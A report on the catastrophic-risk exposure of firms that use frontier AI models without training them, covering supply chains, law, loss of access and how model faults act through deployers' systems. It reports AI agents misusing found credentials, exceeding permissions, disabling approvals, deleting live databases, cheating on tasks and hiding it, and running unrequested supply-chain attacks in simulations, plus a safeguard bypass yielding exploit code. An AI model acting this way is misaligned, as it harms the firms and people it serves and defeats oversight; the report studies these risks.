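# Does a company that uses frontier AI models but does not train them still carry catastrophic risk?

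## The companies, the models and the meaning of catastrophic risk

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A small number of companies train them, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and far more organisations use them, including hospitals, banks, manufacturers and public agencies. Hardly any of these users hold a copy of a frontier model. Most have access through an application programming interface (API), a set of commands by which one program calls another. With API access, the model stays on machines belonging to its developer or a cloud provider, and the customer's software sends it requests over the network. Other users have no contract with a developer and use a frontier model because a supplier has built one into software they already had.

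Developers and lawmakers discuss these models in terms of catastrophic risk, which is roughly the chance of harm on the scale of mass casualties or very large economic damage. Many companies that buy access to frontier models conclude that this risk is not theirs because they do not train the models. That reasoning uses a fact about who creates a danger to draw a conclusion about who is exposed to it.

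### What the claim gets right

A model's ability to help with a biological weapon, or to find exploitable flaws in software, comes mainly from its training, in which the company using it takes no part. The developer is also often best placed to limit that ability. In *Regulating AI Agents*, a legal study of systems that carry out long sequences of actions with little supervision, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that developers can address some risks most effectively in the model itself. For example, they argue that restricting prohibited content once, in the model, is more reliable than having overlapping safeguards at every downstream firm.

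Lawmakers have mostly followed the same logic. California's main statute on the subject, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, places its safety duties on a "frontier developer", meaning a person who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenues above $500 million. In the EU, the extra obligations for models that pose systemic risk (evaluations, incident reporting, cybersecurity) fall on the providers of those models, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A hospital that buys access to such a model has none of these particular duties.

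A developer still cannot finish the work of safety before delivery. The California legislature found that collective safety "will depend in part" on developers taking due care, which leaves the rest of the responsibility unassigned. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that some risk management has to happen in deployment, because a developer cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only once a customer has connected the model to particular tools in a particular setting.

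### One request through the chain

Three roles recur in the law and in contracts. The developer trains the model and is known in EU law as the provider of a general-purpose AI model. An integrator builds and sells a product on a model that another firm trained. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act (European Commission) classes integrators as "downstream providers", a term that also covers firms that build on their own models. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) adds the fine-tuner, a firm that trains an existing model further.

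The word "deploy" can mislead, because California's SB 53 defines it as making a frontier model available to a third party. The term therefore covers the developer that releases a model but not the hospital that uses it. Gardhouse and colleagues note that, under the AI Act as amended in 2026, a firm takes on the role of a system's provider if it changes the system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk.

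For example, a hospital ward clerk might open a records product, attach a patient's file and ask the built-in assistant for a discharge summary. The assistant uses one of Anthropic's Claude models, which the product's vendor accesses through Amazon Bedrock, the service on which Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs other companies' models. To the hospital, the vendor is a third party, and AWS and Anthropic are fourth parties, meaning suppliers to its supplier.

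The hospital controls the first step. It decides which staff may use the assistant, which records and tools the assistant can access, and whether anyone checks a summary before it enters the patient's notes.

The vendor comes next and can see the whole request. Its software adds standing instructions that the clerk never reads, fetches documents, selects a model and sends everything on. The vendor can change any of this, including the model, without any action by the hospital. Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, is a documented example. In January 2026 Microsoft began treating Anthropic as a subprocessor, a supplier that handles customers' data on its behalf, and turned Anthropic's models on by default for most commercial customers outside the EU, the UK and the EFTA countries. An American hospital could therefore acquire a fourth party without changing its settings. Its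 administrator could switch the models off, but the hospital would lose some features. Microsoft lists its subprocessors publicly and notifies customers who subscribe to updates, so a customer who does neither the reading nor the subscribing may miss a change. A separate setting for Copilot inside Word, Excel and PowerPoint is on by default even for EU, EFTA and UK customers who opened their accounts after 25 March 2026, and Microsoft encourages all administrators to check it.

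At the third step, AWS runs its own copy of the developer's software in accounts that the developer cannot enter, so, according to AWS, the developer cannot see the logs, prompts or answers. AWS itself may keep them to detect abuse. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 became exceptions in June 2026. According to AWS's *Data retention*, a customer using either model had to let AWS share its prompts and answers with Anthropic, which could hold them for up to 30 days for safety purposes. If the customer's settings forbade sharing, AWS blocked the request. The "customer" is whoever holds the AWS account, which in the clerk's case is the vendor. The prompts describe the hospital's patients, but the hospital can influence this sharing only through its contract with the vendor.

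Anthropic has since revised the policy. In September, its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system that keeps the data for misuse detection in cloud storage the customer controls. Until the system is ready, Anthropic is offering eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. Monitoring remains a condition of use, as The Stack, a technology news site, reported.

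Under Bedrock's ordinary terms, the developer cannot read the clerk's request, but it has already determined most of what happens to that request by training the model and setting the safeguards around it. Recent Claude models come with classifiers, automated checks that can decline a request. On Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, the classifiers examine everything the model reads, and Anthropic warns that files or search results can trigger them, as can anything the user typed. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for programmers, says the biology classifier sometimes declines beneficial life-sciences work, which matters to a hospital with a laboratory. The vendor's software receives the refusal as a normal response with a code in one field, not as an error. If the vendor's programmers test only for errors, the software could file an empty summary as a finished one.

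A vendor can have a second model answer requests that the first declines. On Anthropic's own API, the vendor can let Anthropic choose the substitute, but Anthropic does not publish the routing for each model. After a switch there, later turns of the same conversation may go straight to the substitute for about an hour. Each response includes the name of the model that produced it, so the vendor can always check which model answered, and the clerk can too if the vendor's screen displays the name. The data rules also depend on which model answers. When Fable 5 declines a request on Bedrock and the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it, AWS applies the rules for Opus 4.8 and does not share that answer with Anthropic.

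The answer then goes back through AWS to the vendor, whose software may filter it, reformat it or act on it before the clerk sees anything. Only people at the hospital can tell whether the summary fits the patient, and what will follow if it does not. Gardhouse and colleagues describe this as an asymmetry in the chain, in which model developers have more technical expertise and resources, while integrators and deployers know more about the setting. Neither side knows enough to judge the whole risk alone.

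### Catastrophic risk and systemic risk in law

SB 53 attaches numbers to the word catastrophic. In the text that AGORA reproduces, the harm in question is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property losses above $1 billion. The risk of it must be foreseeable and material, and a frontier developer must stand to contribute materially to the harm by building, storing, using or supplying its model. The harm must arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of the following:

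- provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts, without meaningful human oversight, in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Lawmakers excluded three cases from the definition of catastrophic risk: information publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than such a model, lawful federal government activity, and harm from a model combined with other software where the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

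Harm therefore does not meet the definition through size alone. If a model's arithmetic error led a hospital group to give wrong doses, and 60 patients died although nurses had approved each dose, the deaths would exceed the threshold but fall outside the definition, because none of the listed causes was present. An outage would also fall outside it, however much it cost. The definition also depends on the developer's conduct, so a hospital's use of a model counts only where the developer's decision to supply that model materially contributed to the harm.

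The EU AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" and sets no casualty threshold for it. Article 3 ties the term to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must be specific to such capabilities and have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, which runs from the firms that develop models to those that deploy them.

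Examples in the European Commission's *Recital 110*, an explanatory passage accompanying the articles, include major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control, and a chain reaction that affects an entire city or field of activity. The recital also lists discrimination and disinformation, so the category is wider than catastrophe in the ordinary sense. The Act's voluntary code of practice, as Gardhouse and colleagues summarise it, requires developers who follow it to assess at least four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive cyber capability and harmful manipulation.

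The recital also lists factors that influence systemic risk, including a model's level of autonomy and its access to tools. Developers set the outer limits of both, and integrators and deployers choose within those limits. For example, a hospital makes such a choice when it lets an assistant write to its prescribing system.

A deployer can use California's figures to judge whether a harm it might cause or suffer would be large enough to count as catastrophic. California's list of causes is less useful for this, because lawmakers wrote it to define what developers must assess, and an error that the list omits could still kill 60 people. The European definition adds that harm can be spread across many firms and reach a catastrophic total even if each firm suffers only a modest share.

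### A firm's ruin and a loss to society

Boards tend to use "catastrophic" for anything that would close the company, so the threshold depends on that company's finances. A loss of $30 million could close a small hospital, but it is only 3 per cent of California's $1 billion threshold for property damage. The AI Act uses a separate term, "serious incident", for failures far below systemic risk, including those that cause a single death.

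A loss can also be very large in total without bankrupting any one company. If a single defect cost 600 hospitals $2 million each, the total would be $1.2 billion, yet all 600 might survive. Many people can even be harmed through a company that stays solvent, at least until the claims arrive. An assessment limited to the company's own risk of bankruptcy would miss both cases.

### Three kinds of exposure

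Frontier AI can harm a firm, or harm others through the firm, in three ways, none of which requires the firm to have trained a model.

A firm is exposed as a customer when it is harmed through something it buys. For example, the AI assistant that drafts a hospital's discharge summaries might stop working on a busy night, leaving patients unable to go home.

A firm has exposure as a channel when harm reaches others through its own use of a model. For example, a hospital has this exposure when an AI agent with access to its prescribing system changes doses incorrectly and patients take them.

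Exposure as a bystander is harm from frontier AI that reaches a firm whether or not it buys any. For example, criminals could use a frontier model to break into a hospital's network and lock its patient records, even if the hospital has never signed an AI contract.

One event can involve more than one of these. An intruder who enters through the hospital's own assistant and steals patients' data harms the hospital as a customer and, through the hospital, its patients. The distinction still matters for what a firm can do and how large the loss can be. A hospital that removes every AI product from its wards, including those inside other software, ends its exposure as a customer and as a channel, but its exposure as a bystander stays the same. A customer can lose roughly the value of its business at most, whereas the harm that passes through a channel depends on how many people the system can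 reach.

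## Losing access to a model the business depends on

A firm can lose access to a model, for an hour or permanently, because of a data centre fault, a dispute between two suppliers or a government order. This is the simplest form of exposure as a customer, since the firm is harmed even if the model never gives a wrong answer. The amount of harm depends largely on how much notice the firm gets and what still works afterwards.

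### Outages, retirements and other ordinary losses

An outage comes without notice and can stop every model on the affected service, old and new, while other developers' models usually keep running (a later section covers outages at several suppliers at once). Suppliers measure reliability as availability, the share of the year in which a service works. Availability of 99 per cent means about 88 hours of downtime a year, and 99.9 per cent means just under nine. Those 88 hours could be spread over the year at a quarter of an hour a day, or come as a single stretch of more than three and a half days, which would be much harder for a hospital to cope with.

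Retirement, in which a developer shuts down an old version, is less disruptive because developers normally announce the date weeks or months ahead and already sell a successor. New versions do arrive quickly. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and has since released Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2*. Programmers specify a version by its exact name, so requests for a retired version fail until somebody edits the software. The firm then has to test the new version on its own work, because instructions that suited one version can give different results on the next.

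A supplier can also withdraw a model from some customers for commercial reasons. On 30 June Anthropic told subscribers on several plans that their subscriptions would include Fable 5 for one more week, after which they would pay by use. *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* (Willison, 2026) attributes the plan to a shortage of computing capacity and its reversal in July to competition from OpenAI. After the reversal, users on the cheaper team plan still had to buy credits. Sometimes a developer takes away only part of what a model can do, and if the limit is hidden, customers may see only worse answers. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew hidden limits on the model's capabilities in June after AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage".

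The recent safety pauses have mainly delayed models that customers were waiting for. OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models and postponed early training of the next one from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A firm that planned around a forthcoming model has to wait, but it keeps the models it already uses. A pause that covered models already in service would be much more disruptive.

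Insolvency is the hardest loss to plan for, because the amount of notice customers get depends on how long the failing company can pay its bills. API customers hold no copy of the model, so if its developer failed, they could keep using it only if a buyer or a licensed cloud provider kept it running. Such a failure looks unlikely for the largest developers. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to KTVU. A small integrator is more likely to go bankrupt. Its AI feature would then stop working, even though the underlying model still ran normally for everyone else. A customer could contract directly with the developer but would have to rebuild the integrator's instructions, connections and tests.

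### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A government order can cut off access to a model as suddenly as an outage, and for much longer. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme.

Anthropic received an export-control directive at 5:21pm Eastern time that Friday, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive took effect immediately and barred every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers, even an American hospital with an entirely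 American staff. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic, the company under the order, later gave its own account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It said the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, wrote that the Commerce Department had never explained its decision.

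Anthropic objected that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and its own Opus 4.8, could find the same ones. Every model it tested could also reproduce the exploit. Anthropic ran these comparisons itself, however, and had a strong commercial reason to play the finding down. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted it to do so through a transparent statutory process. It also argued that if one narrow bypass justified a recall, all frontier developers would have to stop releasing models. Whether Anthropic was right made no difference to whether its customers could use the model on Saturday morning.

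Customers regained access in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to more than a hundred companies and some government agencies, but kept Fable 5 unavailable, according to Zafar. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic promised to search for security weaknesses and fix them, contribute to standards for later models and tell the government about malicious use (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 on its own services on 1 July, but customers who used it through AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft had only a promise of access "as quickly as possible".

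When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic had also added a classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases and, by Anthropic's account, flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests. A firm that had tested Fable 5 before the suspension therefore had reason to test it again.

The suspension lasted just over 18 days, nearly five times the downtime that 99 per cent availability allows in a year. Even if Fable 5 had run perfectly for the rest of the year, its availability would have been only about 95 per cent.

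Evidence of the damage is thin. Jan Karstens, chief technology officer of the automation company Avantra, said in ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* that teams which had assumed any model could vanish "barely noticed", while everyone else "had to scramble", but this is one supplier's impression. Sharma, writing in the Indian trade publication *Express Computer*, cautions that Fable 5 was too new for the episode to prove that firms depended on it in critical work. That newness probably limited the damage, and the same order against a model that firms had built on for a year would have been far more harmful. A law-firm guide in the National Law Review called the directive the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model, so there is no past record for estimating how often such orders will come.

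### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

A government can also bar a customer from using a model that is still running. Anthropic's contracts with the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told the Department to include "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts, and in February Anthropic refused. On 3 March he determined that Claude presented a supply-chain risk. Three days later the Department ordered Anthropic's products removed as soon as practical and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a small news site's article that draws on the court's opinion.

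Hegseth had issued the designations under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts. In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, holding that the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, the statute behind it, does not require malicious intent by the supplier. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote that a rehearing was likely, but the court had not yet decided, and the designation upheld in September stands until it does.

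The effect on military contractors depends on what the Department asks of them. They don't have to remove Anthropic's products unless a contracting officer directs them to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Some may still have to find out where they use Claude in government work, directly or indirectly, and report it, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Whether a direction would cover general office work depends on the case, so a manufacturer could lose Claude for designing a missile part but keep it for marketing. It could still use other developers' models, but moving to an older Claude model would not help because the designation covers Anthropic's whole range.

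### OpenAI's plan to end Cursor's access

Cursor is an integrator whose popular AI coding tool offers models from several developers. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of the company on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November. It cited earlier contract violations by other companies belonging to Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX. OpenAI had a limited time to cancel its contract after a change of ownership, and it gave Cursor the maximum notice the contract allowed, 76 days. It also said it would not supply Cursor with future models, including Astra, its next release.

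Cursor's customers had no say in this. European law would not have helped them much, since its cloud-switching rules only protect customers who choose to leave a provider, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*. But they could still use the existing models during the notice period, and afterwards a developer could have connected a personal OpenAI account at standard prices. According to Hart (2026), in *OpenAI Terminates Cursor Model Supply After SpaceX's $60 Billion Acquisition*, Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell put OpenAI's share of the tool's AI traffic at only 5 per cent, though he had an interest in making the loss look small.

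The cut-off never happened. On 12 November OpenAI extended access without naming a new end date, as Clubic reported in *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December OpenAI announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the tool, which SpaceX has renamed Grok Build, and adds Astra (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). A customer that spent the autumn moving its programmers to another tool paid for a move it turned out not to need, though a customer that did nothing kept its access only by luck.

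### Dependence inside another vendor's feature

The ward clerk with a discharge-summary button cannot see which model it uses, as Cursor's users could. According to Sharma, such dependence builds up because the AI arrives as an optional feature in software the firm already pays for, the contract stays an ordinary software contract, and the firm records a new feature in its internal approval when it should record a new supplier. One product may use a model to summarise support tickets, another to sort security alerts, and a third to draft notes for finance staff.

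Companies can also depend on a model indirectly, through large IT contractors. The day before the June suspension, Tata Consultancy Services announced that it would build Claude-powered products for clients in financial services, healthcare and the public sector. DXC Technology has agreed to integrate Claude into systems that banks and airlines rely on. A bank that uses DXC could come to depend on Anthropic without knowing it.

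When a model becomes unavailable, the developer notifies the company that holds the contract. OpenAI notified SpaceX, not the businesses whose programmers used Cursor. A hospital would hear from its software vendor, if at all, and its technicians could not easily tell whether the cause was a government order, a fault at AWS or a bug in the vendor's code. Firms may also be using a model they never chose. The guide in the National Law Review advised companies to search their systems for model names, aliases and routing rules, and warned especially about software that automatically adopts the latest model. Such software could have moved a firm onto Fable 5 during the model's first three days on sale.

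The vendor might instead keep the feature running on another model, leaving the hospital to rely on one that nobody there had tested. The same guide recommends checking customer commitments, data restrictions, validation procedures and sector rules before rerouting work, but a hospital cannot do this if it does not know the model has changed. Sharma suggests that buyers ask each vendor whether they can turn off the AI feature and keep the core product. Without that option, the hospital would lose its whole records system instead of only its draft summaries.

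### What switching costs

Much of the work in switching models is moving a firm's prompts, its connections to other software and the tests it uses to judge the answers. Charles Radclyffe, chief executive of the software company EA Global AI, told ITPro that customers signing long contracts should secure the right to export these along with their data. Karstens expects portability to become a real problem within one to two years, as developers such as Anthropic draw customers' documents, slides and projects into their own tools.

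The survey evidence comes from Zapier, a vendor of software for automating work, which polled 500 US executives in 2026. According to ITPro, the results suggest that 47 per cent of enterprises would stop functioning properly if their main AI vendor shut off its service the next day, and that 27 per cent rely on AI vendors for nearly all their operations. Of the executives, 81 per cent were at least slightly nervous about being locked into contracts, and 29 per cent were very concerned. Almost half worried about moving their data and relying too heavily on one vendor, and 37 per cent worried about having a single point of failure.

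The 47 per cent figure is better evidence of how dependent executives feel than of how many firms would actually stop. The executives were estimating, and nobody had tested their estimates by switching anything off. Zapier sells connections between applications from many suppliers, so it stands to gain when customers worry about depending on one. The poll also assumed the loss of an entire vendor overnight, which is harsher than what happened in June, when Anthropic's customers lost only two models.

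### When lost access endangers lives

Most firms could fall back on an older model or manual work, so an 18-day suspension would mean delay and overtime. Suppose a hospital discharges 60 patients a day and its AI assistant saves staff 15 minutes on each discharge summary. Without it, the hospital would need 15 more staff hours a day, or 270 over the 18 days. Some patients would wait longer for a bed, which is a real problem, but a well-run hospital could manage it. What happened in June partly supports this argument, since Opus 4.8 was available throughout.

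The reply is much weaker where the work cannot wait. If a dispatch centre used a model to rank emergency calls, an hour's outage on a busy night could do more harm than three weeks without discharge summaries. The Pentagon similarly argued that lives could be lost if Claude refused to cooperate during active operations, and the appeals court found that concern reasonable, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

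A firm also can't rely on manual work as a fallback once it has let go of the people who did it. If ten clerks with a model handle what once took forty, those ten can do about a quarter of the load by hand. An older model doesn't help if none of the supplier's models are available, or if safety rules require weeks of checks before staff may use a substitute. Staff also use a fallback only if they know that something has failed, and they have no reason to start writing summaries themselves if the records system files empty ones as finished.

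A whole sector would be in danger only if many organisations lost the same model at once, used it for work that others urgently need, and had too few people or substitutes to cover the gap. The June order met the first condition in a single evening, when every customer of Fable 5 in every country lost access. The model was only three days old, so hospitals and banks had not had time to build much on it. If they lost a model they had relied on for years, their ability to manage without it would depend on having kept and tested a fallback, which a later section discusses.

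## How a model's faults act through the deployer's own systems

A model can also do harm while it is running normally. Every model has some faults left over from training, and when a firm connects a model to its records, bank account or machines, those faults can cause damage through them. The firm may suffer the damage itself, as a customer, or pass it on to the people it serves, as a channel.

### From training to an action in the firm's name

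Training adjusts a model until its output scores well on an enormous number of tasks. No programmer writes the resulting behaviour line by line, so a model can pick up tendencies that its developer did not want. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, attributes most misbehaviour in coding work to two such tendencies. The models are too eager to finish the task, and they treat an action as permitted unless somebody has clearly prohibited it.

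These tendencies can have little effect until a deployer gives the model data, tools and permissions. In one simulated case from the system card, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra used the access it already had to look inside a running service, where it found a secret credential. It then used the credential to read messages in Slack, a workplace messaging system, as if it were that service. Nobody had approved this use of the credential, but it was valid, so nothing about it would have caused Slack to reject the request.

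Most business systems check whose credentials come with a request but cannot check whether anyone at the firm intended it. A bank makes a payment when the instruction comes from an authorised account, and a cloud host deletes files when it receives a valid command. These systems therefore treat an agent's mistake as the firm's own decision.

The Slack case came from an OpenAI experiment that used 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past work. Astra produced the next step in each task, while another model simulated the tools. A monitoring model flagged 34 of Astra's responses, or 0.063 per cent, as serious, meaning that a reasonable user would probably not expect the action and would strongly object to it. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, received 73 such flags. At Astra's rate, a firm whose agents completed 10,000 similar tasks a day would have about six serious cases daily. OpenAI warns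 that its internal work differs from its customers', so the firm's actual rate could be higher or lower. The monitor also relied partly on the models' written reasoning, and may have missed misbehaviour that the reasoning did not mention.

### One fault at three levels of permission

Suppose a hospital uses a model to remove duplicate entries from patients' medication lists. In one list in 500, the model treats a morning prescription and an evening prescription for the same drug as duplicates. The expected number of patients affected is the number of lists times this error rate times the share of errors that nobody catches.

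If the model is only allowed to draft, it suggests changes and a pharmacist types in the ones she accepts. If she handles 100 lists a day, she sees a wrong suggestion about once every five days. If she misses one error in 20, a patient loses a dose about once every 100 days.

The hospital might then let the model prepare each change so that the pharmacist only has to click "approve". This is quicker, but after hundreds of correct suggestions she may read new ones less carefully. If she now misses one error in five, a patient loses a dose about every 25 days.

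Finally, the hospital gives an agent permission to edit every record and has it work through 20,000 lists overnight. By morning, 40 patients have lost their evening dose, and no one has checked any of the changes. The error rate is still one in 500, but the expected harm per night is 4,000 times the drafting tool's expected harm per day, because the agent handles 200 times as many lists and the hospital has removed a check that caught 19 errors in 20.

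The harm a model can do depends on the type of actions it takes as well as the number. A firm can sometimes recover a wrong payment, but when an agent deploys faulty code, the code reaches every user of the product, and an agent that operates an infusion pump can injure a patient before anyone notices the command. The developer's training largely determines how often the model makes such mistakes, while the deployer decides how much each one can affect.

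A firm's list of permissions may also understate what an agent can do. In other simulated cases from OpenAI, Astra added test users to a workspace after the application had refused it access, and gave an automated helper more permissions than its job needed, with the approval step turned off. In December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published a more extreme result. Two Astra models, given a connection to a simulated company network but no login details, gained administrative control of their target in every completed run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

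That result shows what the models can do when told to attack. AISI had also disabled their safeguards and provided no security team to respond, and a mistake in the network's configuration made the starting position easier than AISI had intended. The result still matters to a firm that relies on withholding a password to keep an agent out of its payroll system.

### Two companies that lost live data

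In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out an AI coding agent made by Replit. According to his social media posts, which Fortune (2025) reported, the agent deleted a live company database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. This happened during a freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the live system. The freeze evidently had not removed the agent's ability to make changes.

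PocketOS, a startup that sells software to car rental businesses, had a similar loss on 24 April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, said that a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's production database with a single call to its cloud provider, Railway (Live Science, *I violated every principle I was given*). The same call deleted the backups, and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Railway's chief executive later helped restore data, although ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) estimated that a full reconstruction would take weeks.

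Both accounts come from founders describing failures of products they had bought, and Crane blamed "systemic failures" at his suppliers. He also published the agent's explanation that it had guessed and skipped basic checks. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a model can generate a plausible explanation without any reliable record of why it acted.

The role of permissions is much clearer. PocketOS had given the agent production-level access to live infrastructure, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. The same command would have done little damage in a test environment. Tom's Hardware adds that Railway's design made the damage much worse by letting one command reach the backups too. The car rental businesses depended on these arrangements but had chosen neither the agent nor its permissions.

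Both losses were far below the legal thresholds for catastrophe, but an agent with the same access to a hospital's prescribing records could do far more harm in nine seconds.

### Goals pursued in unintended ways

A model that has learned to complete tasks may complete them in a way its user would have rejected. AISI calls one version of this "cheating", and reported in July 2026 that every model it had tested for cheating had attempted it. The models did not reliably disclose the cheating when asked, and their written reasoning often omitted it.

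OpenAI tested for similar behaviour in office work. It placed its models in realistic applications for email, messaging, web browsing, project management and sales, then made the tasks difficult with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions. Every task could be completed safely. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, which is written instructions telling the model when to stop and ask the user, for example before a purchase. The table gives the percentage of bad outcomes.

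| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1 | 8.8 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Unauthorised outside message | 12.9 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Weakened security | 8.1 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Destructive action | 2.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

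The policy cut Sol's unauthorised transactions by about four-fifths without any change to the model. Integrators and deployers who write an agent's instructions therefore strongly influence its behaviour. The policy made little difference to Astra, whose training had already removed most of the problem, and it did not reduce Astra's data leaks.

OpenAI designed the tests and ran them on its own products. It made the tasks hard on purpose, so these percentages are probably much higher than a firm would see in ordinary work. Even at a small fraction of the 4.3 per cent rate, an agent that made unauthorised payments from a company bank account would be a serious problem for a finance department.

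### Unrequested attacks in the Astra simulations

AISI ran a separate test on Astra before the model's public release, after several incidents in which models had attacked outside organisations during cybersecurity tests (covered in a later section). AISI gave Astra a difficult security exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident, then watched whether it would attack unrelated software projects.

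In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), other language models simulated the whole environment, so Astra touched no real system. AISI also switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are designed to block such activity. This let AISI measure what the model attempts when nothing intervenes.

A supply-chain attack puts malicious code into software that other people use. In UK AISI simulations where nobody had asked for an attack, GPT-6 Astra completed one in 29.2 per cent of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent. GPT-5.5 never completed one, though AISI tested it on a smaller set (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*).

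Clearer instructions made attacks much less common. When AISI took the ten scenarios most likely to produce an attack and told the model plainly that anything not listed was out of scope, complete attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. In earlier AISI results, which OpenAI included in the system card, the rate was lower, at 60 of 499 samples, and fell to 2 of 500 once the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access. Because the rates varied so much between versions of the test, the 29.2 per cent figure is better evidence that the tendency exists than of how often it would appear elsewhere.

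Astra often asked for permission first, but the only reply it got was an automated message telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the message was probably automated. A firm could easily recreate this situation by leaving an agent to work overnight with software that answers every question by telling it to continue.

AISI's main reservation is that Astra may have noticed the simulation and behaved differently as a result. If the model attacked only targets it correctly identified as fake, the results would be much weaker evidence about real systems. But OpenAI notes that in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their instructions.

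Ordinary customers use Astra with the classifiers switched on, so they should expect a figure well below 29.2 per cent. But OpenAI operates these classifiers, and customers cannot inspect them. The classifiers also look for cyberattacks, so they are unlikely to help when an agent deletes the wrong prescription or pays the wrong supplier. AISI suggested that sandboxing (running an agent in a closed environment) and monitoring may also be needed, but warned that both could become less reliable as models improve, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

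### Hidden behaviour from corrupted training data

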